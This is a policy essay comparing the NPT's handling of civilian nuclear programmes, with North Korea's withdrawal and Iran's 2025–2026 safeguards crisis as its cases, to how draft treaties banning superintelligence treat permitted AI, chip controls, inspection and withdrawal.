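North Korea was an early test of the IAEA's stricter approach. It had joined the NPT in December 1985, mainly because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors. Members have 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. For most of that time, a reactor at Yongbyon was making plutonium without inspection. The reactor had a thermal output of about 25 megawatts and ran on natural uranium, so it could make nearly 6 kg of plutonium in 250 days of operation. North Korea called it a power reactor and the nearby reprocessing plant a radiochemical laboratory.

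In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, from damaged fuel. Inspectors took samples, and laboratories dated the plutonium by measuring how much of one isotope had decayed into americium. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in at least three different years. American satellite photographs also showed two places where it might have hidden the waste. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both in February 1993, North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended.

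In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing its operating history. The rods contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium. Former US president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang to calm the crisis, and that October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze the reactor and the reprocessing plant under IAEA seals and cameras. In return, the United States would organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

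The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea removed the seals, expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

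Article X has no provision for reviving an old notice in this way. But the Security Council took no action, and the other treaty members never agreed on whether North Korea had left. At their next meeting, the chairman kept the country's nameplate himself so that members would not have to decide. North Korea separated the plutonium from the rods and tested a weapon in October 2006. It carried out five more tests by September 2017.

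### What North Korea owed to civilian assistance

North Korea's nuclear program began with civilian assistance from the Soviet Union, which trained several hundred of its scientists and engineers from the 1950s and supplied a small research reactor that began operating in 1965. North Korean engineers built the plutonium-producing reactor themselves, following a British design that Britain had made public, and based the reprocessing plant on published plans for a European plant in Belgium. The country's first centrifuges came from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. North Korea had joined the NPT to get power reactors, but it never received any. The Soviet Union collapsed before it could deliver them, and the consortium abandoned its two unfinished reactors in 2006.

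North Korea therefore gained little useful hardware from its membership. The promise of civilian reactors helped persuade it to join the treaty, and joining led to inspections. The inspectors caught it lying within months of arriving.

But the treaty also permitted the reactor and the reprocessing plant. If North Korea had declared all its plutonium truthfully, it could have kept the material under seal until it left the treaty. Inspections began years late but then worked reasonably well. They could not make other governments respond or keep North Korea in the treaty. The exit clause matters more here than in any other case, but a stricter clause would have worked only if governments had been willing to enforce it.

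### Iran's secret sites

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. The United States had supplied Iran's first research reactor, which is still in Tehran. Iran's enrichment technology came from Khan's network, which began selling it centrifuge designs and parts in 1987.

In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The rule then in force for Iran required design information only about six months before nuclear material arrived, so building the plant in secret was not in itself a violation. But in 2003 the IAEA found that Iran had committed violations by not reporting uranium imported from China, the use of some of it to test centrifuges, and laboratory experiments in separating plutonium. According to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, the IAEA and Western governments say Iran also had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran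 has always denied seeking a bomb.

Iran then accepted a stricter rule, known as modified Code 3.1, under which a country must provide design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. In 2007 it announced that it was going back to the old rule. Two years later it told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, just before the United States, Britain and France made the site public. The roughly 3,000 centrifuges planned for Fordow could have supplied only a few percent of the fuel for a large power reactor, but could have turned low-enriched uranium into enough material for one or two bombs a year.

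In 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and then imposed sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

### A year's warning, and then a week's

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. American negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year and keep it there for ten years.

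The main limits allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, which together could do roughly 4,500 SWU of enrichment work a year. Iran could also keep up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. Producing that stock took about 900 of the 5,400 SWU needed for a significant quantity, so the centrifuges would have needed about a year to do the remaining 4,500.

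Inspectors would also monitor Iran's uranium mines and mills for 25 years and its production of centrifuge parts for 20, so a hidden plant would have needed hidden supplies of uranium and centrifuges. Iran agreed to apply an Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 again. The agreement avoided the dispute over Article IV, since Iran could say that the other governments had accepted its right to enrich, and they could say that Iran had accepted limits on it.

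President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the main limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 in February 2021 and started enriching to 60 percent that April. By 2024 US officials estimated the breakout time at one or two weeks.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had nearly 10 tonnes of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent. By the IAEA's planning figure, those 440.9 kg would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched them further. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty has produced and accumulated uranium enriched to that level. Tehran's research reactor uses fuel enriched to only 20 percent.

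Iran made this material at declared plants, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Of all the cases, this is the most serious evidence against the peaceful-use right itself, because Iran did not build the stockpile in secret and better inspection would not have prevented it. According to the IAEA, the Board of Governors based its 12 June 2025 finding of non-compliance on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations, not on the stockpile. The safeguards agreement allowed the Board to act on old uranium traces but did not limit how highly Iran could enrich uranium.

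### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On the day of that vote, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The next day, when inspectors had planned to visit the plant, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States bombed three of the facilities on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. By the end of June, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran for safety reasons.

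On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but Iran took no steps to implement the agreement, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports. Also that September, the Security Council resolutions suspended under the 2015 agreement came back into force. They require Iran to stop enriching uranium, but Iran, Russia and China deny that they are valid. On 20 November the IAEA's Board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

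In February 2026, Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent was still intact. Diplomats thought much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite images showed regular traffic around an entrance.

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The IAEA later identified severe damage to a heavy-water plant, and damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor.

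Bombing can destroy centrifuges, but Iran still has people who know how to make and run them. Iranian officials say enrichment has stopped. If Iran still has its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent, it would not need a large plant to enrich it to 90 percent. Roughly 200 of its more modern centrifuges could do this for a significant quantity of uranium in about six weeks.

### What inspectors can no longer verify

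The table sets out the main gaps in the IAEA's knowledge, from its June 2026 report.

| Subject | Last information | What inspectors cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 440.9 kg in June 2025 | How much remains, and where it is |
| Centrifuges | Access to workshops ended in February 2021 | How many Iran has, and whether it is making more |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Iran's declaration in June 2025 | Where it is, and whether it contains nuclear material |
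| Shielded laboratories that could separate plutonium | No recent monitoring | Whether Iran is separating any |
| Planned reactors | Public announcements | Their designs |

The IAEA repeated in November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. This is not a finding that Iran has diverted any. The uranium may still be in the tunnels, under rubble or somewhere else, and the longer the gap lasts, the harder it will be to check any account Iran eventually gives.

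### Iran's legal claim and the answer to it

Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argues in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that Iran has not suspended its safeguards obligations but cannot perform them under military attack. He cites Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover impossibility of performance and a fundamental change of circumstances. He argues that the IAEA can hardly deny the danger, since it stopped its own inspections because of it. He adds that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of "even 'one gram'" of material, and that the Board had no basis for finding non-compliance without evidence of a breach.

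France, Germany, Britain and the United States reply that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Speaking for all four in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said that the IAEA saw no current technical or safety reason to stay away and could return at short notice. The finding of non-compliance also predates the war. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board can act if the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion, even without proof that diversion occurred.

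Iran's argument is strongest for the bombed sites while attacks continue or appear likely. Iran has a real grievance, because two states attacked facilities that were under inspection, and the IAEA's members have declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. Iran also fears that information it gives inspectors could help its enemies choose targets.

Impossibility is a narrow excuse, however. Article 61 applies when something indispensable to carrying out a treaty has disappeared, and a temporary obstacle justifies only a temporary suspension. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities were not hit in the June 2025 attacks. Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr in June 2026, weeks after the last reported attack there, so the danger has not made every visit impossible. Iran could also have reported on its uranium in writing, though it would have had to trust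 the IAEA to keep the reports confidential.

Iran's conditions for inspections have also gone beyond safety. In June 2026, Yamaguchi and Gambrell reported in *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal* that Iran was demanding a political settlement first. According to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on 29 November that Iran had no objection in principle to readmitting inspectors everywhere, but that the IAEA could not demand access to the attacked sites unless it condemned the attacks. The attacks may deserve condemnation, but condemning them would not make the damaged sites safer to inspect.

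### The September vote and what followed

The Board tried again in June 2026, voting 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to tell Iran to account for its uranium and let inspectors verify it, as JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* reports. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in Islamabad a week later, but the fighting resumed within weeks. Najafi says the United States broke the memorandum.

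On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The four Western governments said the IAEA's Statute had required this step since the finding of June 2025, and that the Board had waited to give Iran time.

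The referral has changed little. Russia and China can veto any new measure, and they joined Iran in saying the referral had no legal basis. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 24 September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

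By 13 November the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, which no inspector has ever seen. Grossi suggested that Iran start with small technical steps to let inspectors return. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", and Grossi reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran refuses to negotiate with the United States about its nuclear programme until the war formally ends. It also wants the United States to lift its naval blockade, pay reparations and release frozen Iranian assets.

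### The debate in Tehran over leaving

Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw from the treaty on 28 March 2026, a month into the war. The bill would also repeal the law that put the 2015 agreement into effect, and support a new arrangement for peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for parliament's national security committee, as saying that the treaty had "brought us no benefit" because it had not protected Iran from attack. He added that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons had not changed.

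After the Board's September vote, lawmakers submitted another urgent bill seeking withdrawal from the treaty. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, reaffirmed the policy against building weapons but said that withdrawal remained a possible response to threats, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, have also called for Iran to reconsider its membership, according to *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), an opinion article from Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet.

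The government has not adopted that position. In November it said that it had not suspended its commitments under the treaty, even as hardliners raised the prospect of a bomb (Grenada Chronicle, *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb*, 2026). On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, said that parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently but that the country's leadership would have to decide first (Vesti.bg, *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО*, 2026).

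Iran may gain more from threatening to leave the treaty than from leaving it. While it remains a member, it can cite Article IV, and Russia and China can defend it as a member whose inspected sites were attacked. Leaving would suggest that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and could bring further attacks before it had one.

### Leaving with the technology

Iran would have a better case for withdrawing under Article X than North Korea had, because the bombing of its inspected nuclear plants counts as an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject. Iran's safeguards agreement would lapse at the end of the three months' notice, since such agreements last only while a country remains in the NPT. Inspectors would lose access to Bushehr, the one Iranian site they have recently been able to visit, and other governments would lose the legal basis for most of their demands.

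Leaving the treaty could also cut off fuel for Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines would normally require Russia to stop supplying it, although Russia might claim an exception or ignore them.

Governments have looked for ways to make withdrawal harder without amending the treaty. In resolution 1887, passed in 2009, the Security Council promised to consider any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a country stays responsible for violations it committed as a member. It also encouraged exporters to write contracts that let them demand their material and equipment back if the buyer leaves the NPT or the IAEA finds it in non-compliance. This right would also cover any plutonium or other bomb material the buyer had made with what they supplied. Some American agreements, including the one with Japan, already contain similar rights.

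Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, proposed that the UN Security Council decide in advance how to treat a country that leaves the treaty after a finding of non-compliance. Such a country would have to keep everything it acquired as a member under permanent safeguards. Review conferences have discussed similar ideas without agreeing on them, partly because some governments see them as new conditions on a sovereign right to leave.

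A duty to return technology would most affect a country that bought its programme from abroad, such as the United Arab Emirates, which could lose the use of its reactors. A legitimate exporter would have little to reclaim from North Korea, which had built its own reactor and reprocessing plant, or from Iran, which makes its own centrifuges from designs it obtained on the black market. Even where a right to reclaim material exists, enforcing it would mean collecting the material from a government that has just decided it may need a nuclear weapon.

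Permanent safeguards would be more useful because they would also cover home-built plants, but they too depend on the departing country admitting inspectors or the Security Council being willing to punish it. The Council did not act in 2003, and in 2026 two of its permanent members voted against even reporting Iran to it.

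## What a draft ban on superintelligence would still permit

The people drafting bans on superintelligence know that North Korea left the NPT and kept everything it had built, and some have written clauses to prevent a repeat. They also want useful AI to stay legal, so, like the NPT's drafters, they have to decide what to permit and how to word it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts of a ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They published it in November as an example for governments to adapt, and acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. The United States and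 China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join.

The draft's preamble is modelled on the NPT's promise of shared benefits, but its wording is weaker. It describes members as "seeking to preserve access" to the benefits of AI and commits them to cooperate only on verification. The NPT also backs up its preamble with Article IV, while the draft has no article on beneficial use. Its permissions are spread across the articles on training, chips and research.

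### What the draft prohibits

Article I of the draft forbids members to develop superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members must also prevent activities that "materially advance" towards it. The ban therefore starts early in development, at what would be a low rung on Alva Myrdal's ladder to the bomb. Scher and colleagues chose this early point because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to produce superintelligence.

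The draft ban's main limits are on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or give a finished model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to a well-funded university laboratory's.

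These limits apply whatever the model is for. Under Article II of the draft, anyone who exceeds them without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, even if the model is meant to diagnose cancer. The NPT's restrictions on nuclear explosives similarly apply whatever their purpose, but its treatment of enrichment plants depends on what they are used for.

A limit on compute would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, in three years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what now takes 27 times as much. Their draft would therefore also restrict research, including research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that work outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips.

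### What stays legal

Existing AI is probably the most valuable thing the draft leaves legal. People could keep using the versions of ChatGPT and similar systems available when the agreement took effect, though developers could add only a limited amount of training. Scher and colleagues accept this because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence themselves, a judgement that is now more than a year old. They warn that checking what a model is being used for is harder than checking whether someone is training a new one, and that checking use will get harder the longer AI advances before an agreement.

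Article IV(4) lets the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, authorise "specific carveouts" for new models. The examples given are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and the body's Director-General can add any other activity he or she considers safe. A carve-out can create a presumption that the body will approve training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, or it can allow supervised runs above the limit at which they are otherwise prohibited. The United States and China, the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, could each veto a carve-out.

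The paragraph says the body "may" authorise these uses. It sets no test for whether an activity is safe, no deadline for a decision and no duty to give reasons for a refusal. It also sets no upper limit on the compute a carve-out may allow. The vetoes protect against a careless Director-General, but they would not stop the United States and China from agreeing to approve each other's very large projects under a medical label. MIRI's summary describes the paragraph as covering "narrow safety or medical purposes", which is narrower than the text.

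Under the second paragraph of Article VIII, AI research for a specific application "is permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The examples include drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. Researchers do not need official approval before they start. But "encouraged" does not oblige anyone to fund the research, share it or supply the equipment.

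The condition about general capabilities is hard to apply, because a better method for teaching a model chemistry may also improve its reasoning about other subjects. The first paragraph of Article VIII is slightly looser than the second, since it exempts application research unless the research advances general capabilities "toward ASI levels" (superintelligence). A method that made models a little better at everything might fall outside the restriction in the first paragraph without qualifying for the permission in the second.

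The technical body can also change the definition of restricted research. If it sees a security risk in waiting, the Director-General can widen the definition immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council must approve the change. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed giving its atomic authority the same power. A scientist's project could therefore be permitted this month and illegal the next. Members may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

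Under the draft, researchers doing permitted work still need separate approval to train a large model. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a cancer model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Article VIII permits the research if it stays specific to cancer, but Article IV prohibits the training run unless the technical body grants a carve-out and neither the United States nor China vetoes it. The hospitals may use only training methods on the body's approved list, and the chips must be at a declared site. Article IV also requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for every run above 10^22 FLOP, and does not say whether a carve-out removes that requirement. The NPT, by contrast, requires a country building an enrichment plant to accept inspection but not to ask permission.

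### Chips as a reward for joining

The draft ban by Scher and colleagues would use access to AI chips to persuade countries to join. Only members could own or operate AI chips whose unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. Members could keep using their chips as long as inspectors could verify how they used them. Scher and colleagues compare this with IAEA safeguards.

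The incentive is stronger than the NPT's, because the NPT did not stop suppliers from trading with outsiders such as India. Under this draft, members would ordinarily refuse to sell chips to a country in India's position. If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would let them respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks. A country outside the agreement might still rent monitored computing time in a member state, though the authors suggest members could ban this too.

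### A country that joins, builds and leaves

Scher and colleagues recognise that a country could use membership to prepare for a violation. In their notes on Article VI, they write that it would be "especially concerning" if a country joined, built up an AI chip industry and then withdrew. They are therefore stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips, because chips typically last only a few years but a factory can keep making new ones. The whole Executive Council must agree to every transfer of the equipment, even between members, and must consider the risk that the buyer will withdraw. Nuclear suppliers make a similar distinction between reactors and enrichment plants, though the NPT does not.

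Article VI(7) also lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications", but not for a stockpile that would shorten breakout time, which for AI is the time from deciding to break the rules to completing the prohibited system. The NPT has no equivalent limit, so governments could only argue about whether any civilian programme needed Iran's 60 percent uranium. A cap on chip production would let the council settle the question of civilian need before the chips were made, though it would have to estimate how many chips medicine and science need.

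Members would accept continuous verification at sites with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. This could involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-running a sample of the declared work to check that it matches. If the technical body could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The body could also require slow connections between chips. Training a large model takes much faster connections than running one, so a site with slow connections could run existing AI but not train its successor. But a country that expelled the inspectors could install faster cables, just as a country could have purified the "denatured" reactor fuel proposed in 1946.

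Chip inspections would not reveal what researchers were working on. Article IX suggests interviewing scientists, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside "selected high-risk organizations". The first example is a project that is hard to distinguish from restricted research, so the authors evidently expect some permitted work to look like prohibited work. They think monitoring is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical.

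The withdrawal clause, Article XV, copies the NPT's condition about "extraordinary events" but requires 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year, the departing country must remove its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. It remains subject to Article XII after it leaves. In principle, this closes the gap that North Korea used. The paper acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea's willingness to endure sanctions. Engineers would also keep their knowledge. The paper mentions stronger options: switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, hardware that needs regular approval from several countries, and putting important data centres in third countries.

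The drafters also considered destroying the chips. They write that a country without existing chips or a supply chain might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. They decided this longer breakout time was not clearly worth giving up the benefits of AI, because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use. Allowing useful AI therefore makes the agreement depend more heavily on inspection.

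Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months. He imagines that a country outside the agreement, which had been far behind, buys enough chips for the largest permitted training run and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could keep members bound while the outsider caught up. In this scenario, Article XV would be little use to a worried member, because it would have to surrender its own chips before leaving. Scher and colleagues would expect members to stop the outsider under Article XII instead. Which notice period is better depends on whether one thinks members would do that.

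### Other drafts and campaign texts

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also sets the main limit at 10^24 FLOP, but he counts higher-precision operations than Scher and colleagues do, so the limits are not exactly equal. His treaty would prohibit the "possession and use" of AI systems above the limit as well as their development. Read literally, this would require people to stop using many existing models, and the treaty has no procedure for exempting medical or scientific models. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow national safety rules. Below 10^21 FLOP, the treaty sets no compute-based rule.

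Miotti's Article VII comes closest to the NPT's promise to share technology. Members would have to negotiate in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world, but the duty doesn't cover sharing chips or know-how. His Article XI protects each country's right to regulate AI more strictly. Its opening words, "Nothing in this Treaty affects the right", resemble the NPT's peaceful-use right, but the provision is closer to Article VII of the NPT, which protects the right to make regional treaties against nuclear weapons.

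*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. It has the same compute limits as MIRI's agreement and almost the same list of carve-outs, but gives more countries a vote on them. A council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would approve carve-outs by a two-thirds vote, so no country could block one alone. If the agency does not respond within 30 days to a report of a planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the run counts as approved. This favours the applicant, but the agency can extend the period as often as it likes, subject to appeal. Members could also make voluntary contributions towards beneficial uses of safe AI in other countries.

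Some 68,000 people signed the "Statement on Superintelligence", a short campaign text, in late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths* (2026). Its operative sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. That sentence mentions no permitted uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), co-written by a member of the campaign group PauseAI, proposes building the limits into hardware, for example with chips that stop working without a licence. Whoever issued the licences would then control in practice which uses continued, regardless of what a treaty permitted.

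### A right, a permission or silence

The table compares how these texts treat beneficial use.

| Text | Legal form | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article IV | A right that the treaty preserves, subject to conditions | Nobody in advance, though suppliers may decline to sell |
| Scher and colleagues, Article IV(4) | A discretionary permission to train | The Director-General, the United States or China |
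| Scher and colleagues, Article VIII(2) | A standing permission to do research | The technical body, by redrawing the boundary |
| If Anyone Builds It, Article IV(4) | A discretionary permission to train | The Director-General, or any six of the 15 council members |
| Miotti, below 10^24 FLOP | Silence up to 10^21, national regulation above it | National regulators |
| Statement on Superintelligence, operative sentence | Silence | Nobody named |

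Whether a treaty grants a right or a discretionary permission affects who has to prove what. Iran can cite Article IV and challenge other governments to show that it has broken a rule. A developer who needs permission has to persuade the authority first, and has no right to cite if the authority refuses. Under a discretionary permission, governments can also stop a project because it looks dangerous, without waiting for a violation. Sokolski complained that the usual reading of the NPT does not let them do this.

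An activity that a treaty doesn't mention usually stays legal, since states may generally do what they have not agreed to give up. But if the members later tighten the limit, a country that wants to continue the activity has no specific provision to cite. When a short campaign text doesn't mention medicine, it is probably only because the signatories were asking for a ban on something else.

An argument like Iran's would most likely begin with Article VIII(2). A government that wanted a large AI programme could say that members had "permitted and encouraged" drug discovery, that its programme was for this purpose, and that others were breaking their commitment by withholding chips. The condition about general capabilities would then be as contested as "peaceful purposes" has been. The draft handles this better than the NPT because it names a body that can interpret the condition. But only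 the United States and China could overrule that body, and other members might reasonably suspect them of approving their own projects more readily than anyone else's.

A negotiated treaty might also contain a stronger promise than any of these drafts. States without nuclear weapons obtained Article IV only once they joined the NPT negotiations. Researchers and campaigners wrote the AI drafts without needing the agreement of countries that own few chips and hope to benefit from AI. Scher and colleagues expect such countries to join once they understand the danger, but concede that powerful ones will join only if the agreement serves their interests. Those countries could ask for a right to scientific AI in return for joining, and the United States and China would have to decide whether wider membership was worth giving up the power to refuse it.

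## Whether permitted scientific AI would supply a prohibited project

Every detailed draft of a ban on superintelligence leaves some AI legal. A government that wanted to build the illegal kind could use the legal kind to prepare, as some governments have used civilian nuclear programmes. The argument that this would defeat the ban has four premises:

1. Permitted scientific AI uses the same scarce inputs as a project to build superintelligence.
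2. A country that leaves the agreement, or cheats on it, keeps those inputs.
3. The work that remains takes less time than other governments need to notice and respond.
4. Forbidding the permitted work would cost the agreement members or inspection.

The argument needs the premise about cost because governments could otherwise avoid the problem by forbidding scientific AI too. Each premise is true of some kinds of AI and some countries, and much less true of others.

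### The same chips, methods and people

Many scientific AI systems are specialised models, trained on one kind of data to do one kind of task. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Its final training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, or less than 10^22 FLOP even if the chips ran at full speed throughout. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone could train such a model without asking permission.

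Some later models are much larger. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, reported using just over 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, its 2024 protein-design model. Evo 2, a 2025 genome model from the Arc Institute and Nvidia, has 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each letter, so Evo 2 needed about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the draft's limit. Its developers used over 2,000 H100s, the chips companies also bought to train chatbots. Developers of the largest specialised models therefore do compete for the scarce hardware, and nobody could train successors to these models without a carve-out.

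Science would still account for only a small share of the chips that a ban left in place. Companies could keep running existing chatbots for the public, which takes far more chips than Evo 2 did. If a government ended the exception for science but still allowed chatbots, most of the hardware would stay where it is.

Training is the more worrying use because of how the chips have to be connected. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) explained that groups of perhaps 64 chips usually process different data and, after every training step, exchange the changes they have made to the model. When people merely use a finished model, the groups exchange little data. A biologist who wanted AlphaFold's predictions would therefore hardly notice the slow connections that the draft lets inspectors require, but a laboratory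 training the next Evo 2 would need the same fast connections as a prohibited project. Scher warned that better methods for training across distant sites could defeat this safeguard.

Training methods also move between science and general AI. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most chatbots, in a 2017 paper on machine translation. An official who read that paper at the time would probably have classed it as application research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. In the other direction, Evo 2 uses a successor to an architecture that its developers had already tried in a language model. The draft's list of approved methods would stop a laboratory from using a new method in a large run, but the laboratory's researchers would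 still know about it.

The overlap in people is harder to measure. A prohibited project would want staff who can keep 2,000 chips working together for months, and people can learn to do that at a genome laboratory. But few people have run the largest projects. In 2025 David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget for a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, so permitted science would mostly add to a group that is already large.

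Permitted work might also keep experts away from a prohibited project. After the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills, so in 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid the scientists to do peaceful research. Scher and colleagues cite the center as a precedent for keeping track of AI researchers whom a ban would put out of work. If a ban closed the scientific laboratories as well, more researchers would need jobs, and inspectors would find it harder to track them.

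### When "scientific" describes only the use

General models were already strong at mathematics by July 2025. That month, OpenAI announced that an experimental model, which it had not built for mathematics alone, had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and former medallists graded them. Olympiad problems are set for school students and have known solutions, so solving them was not research.

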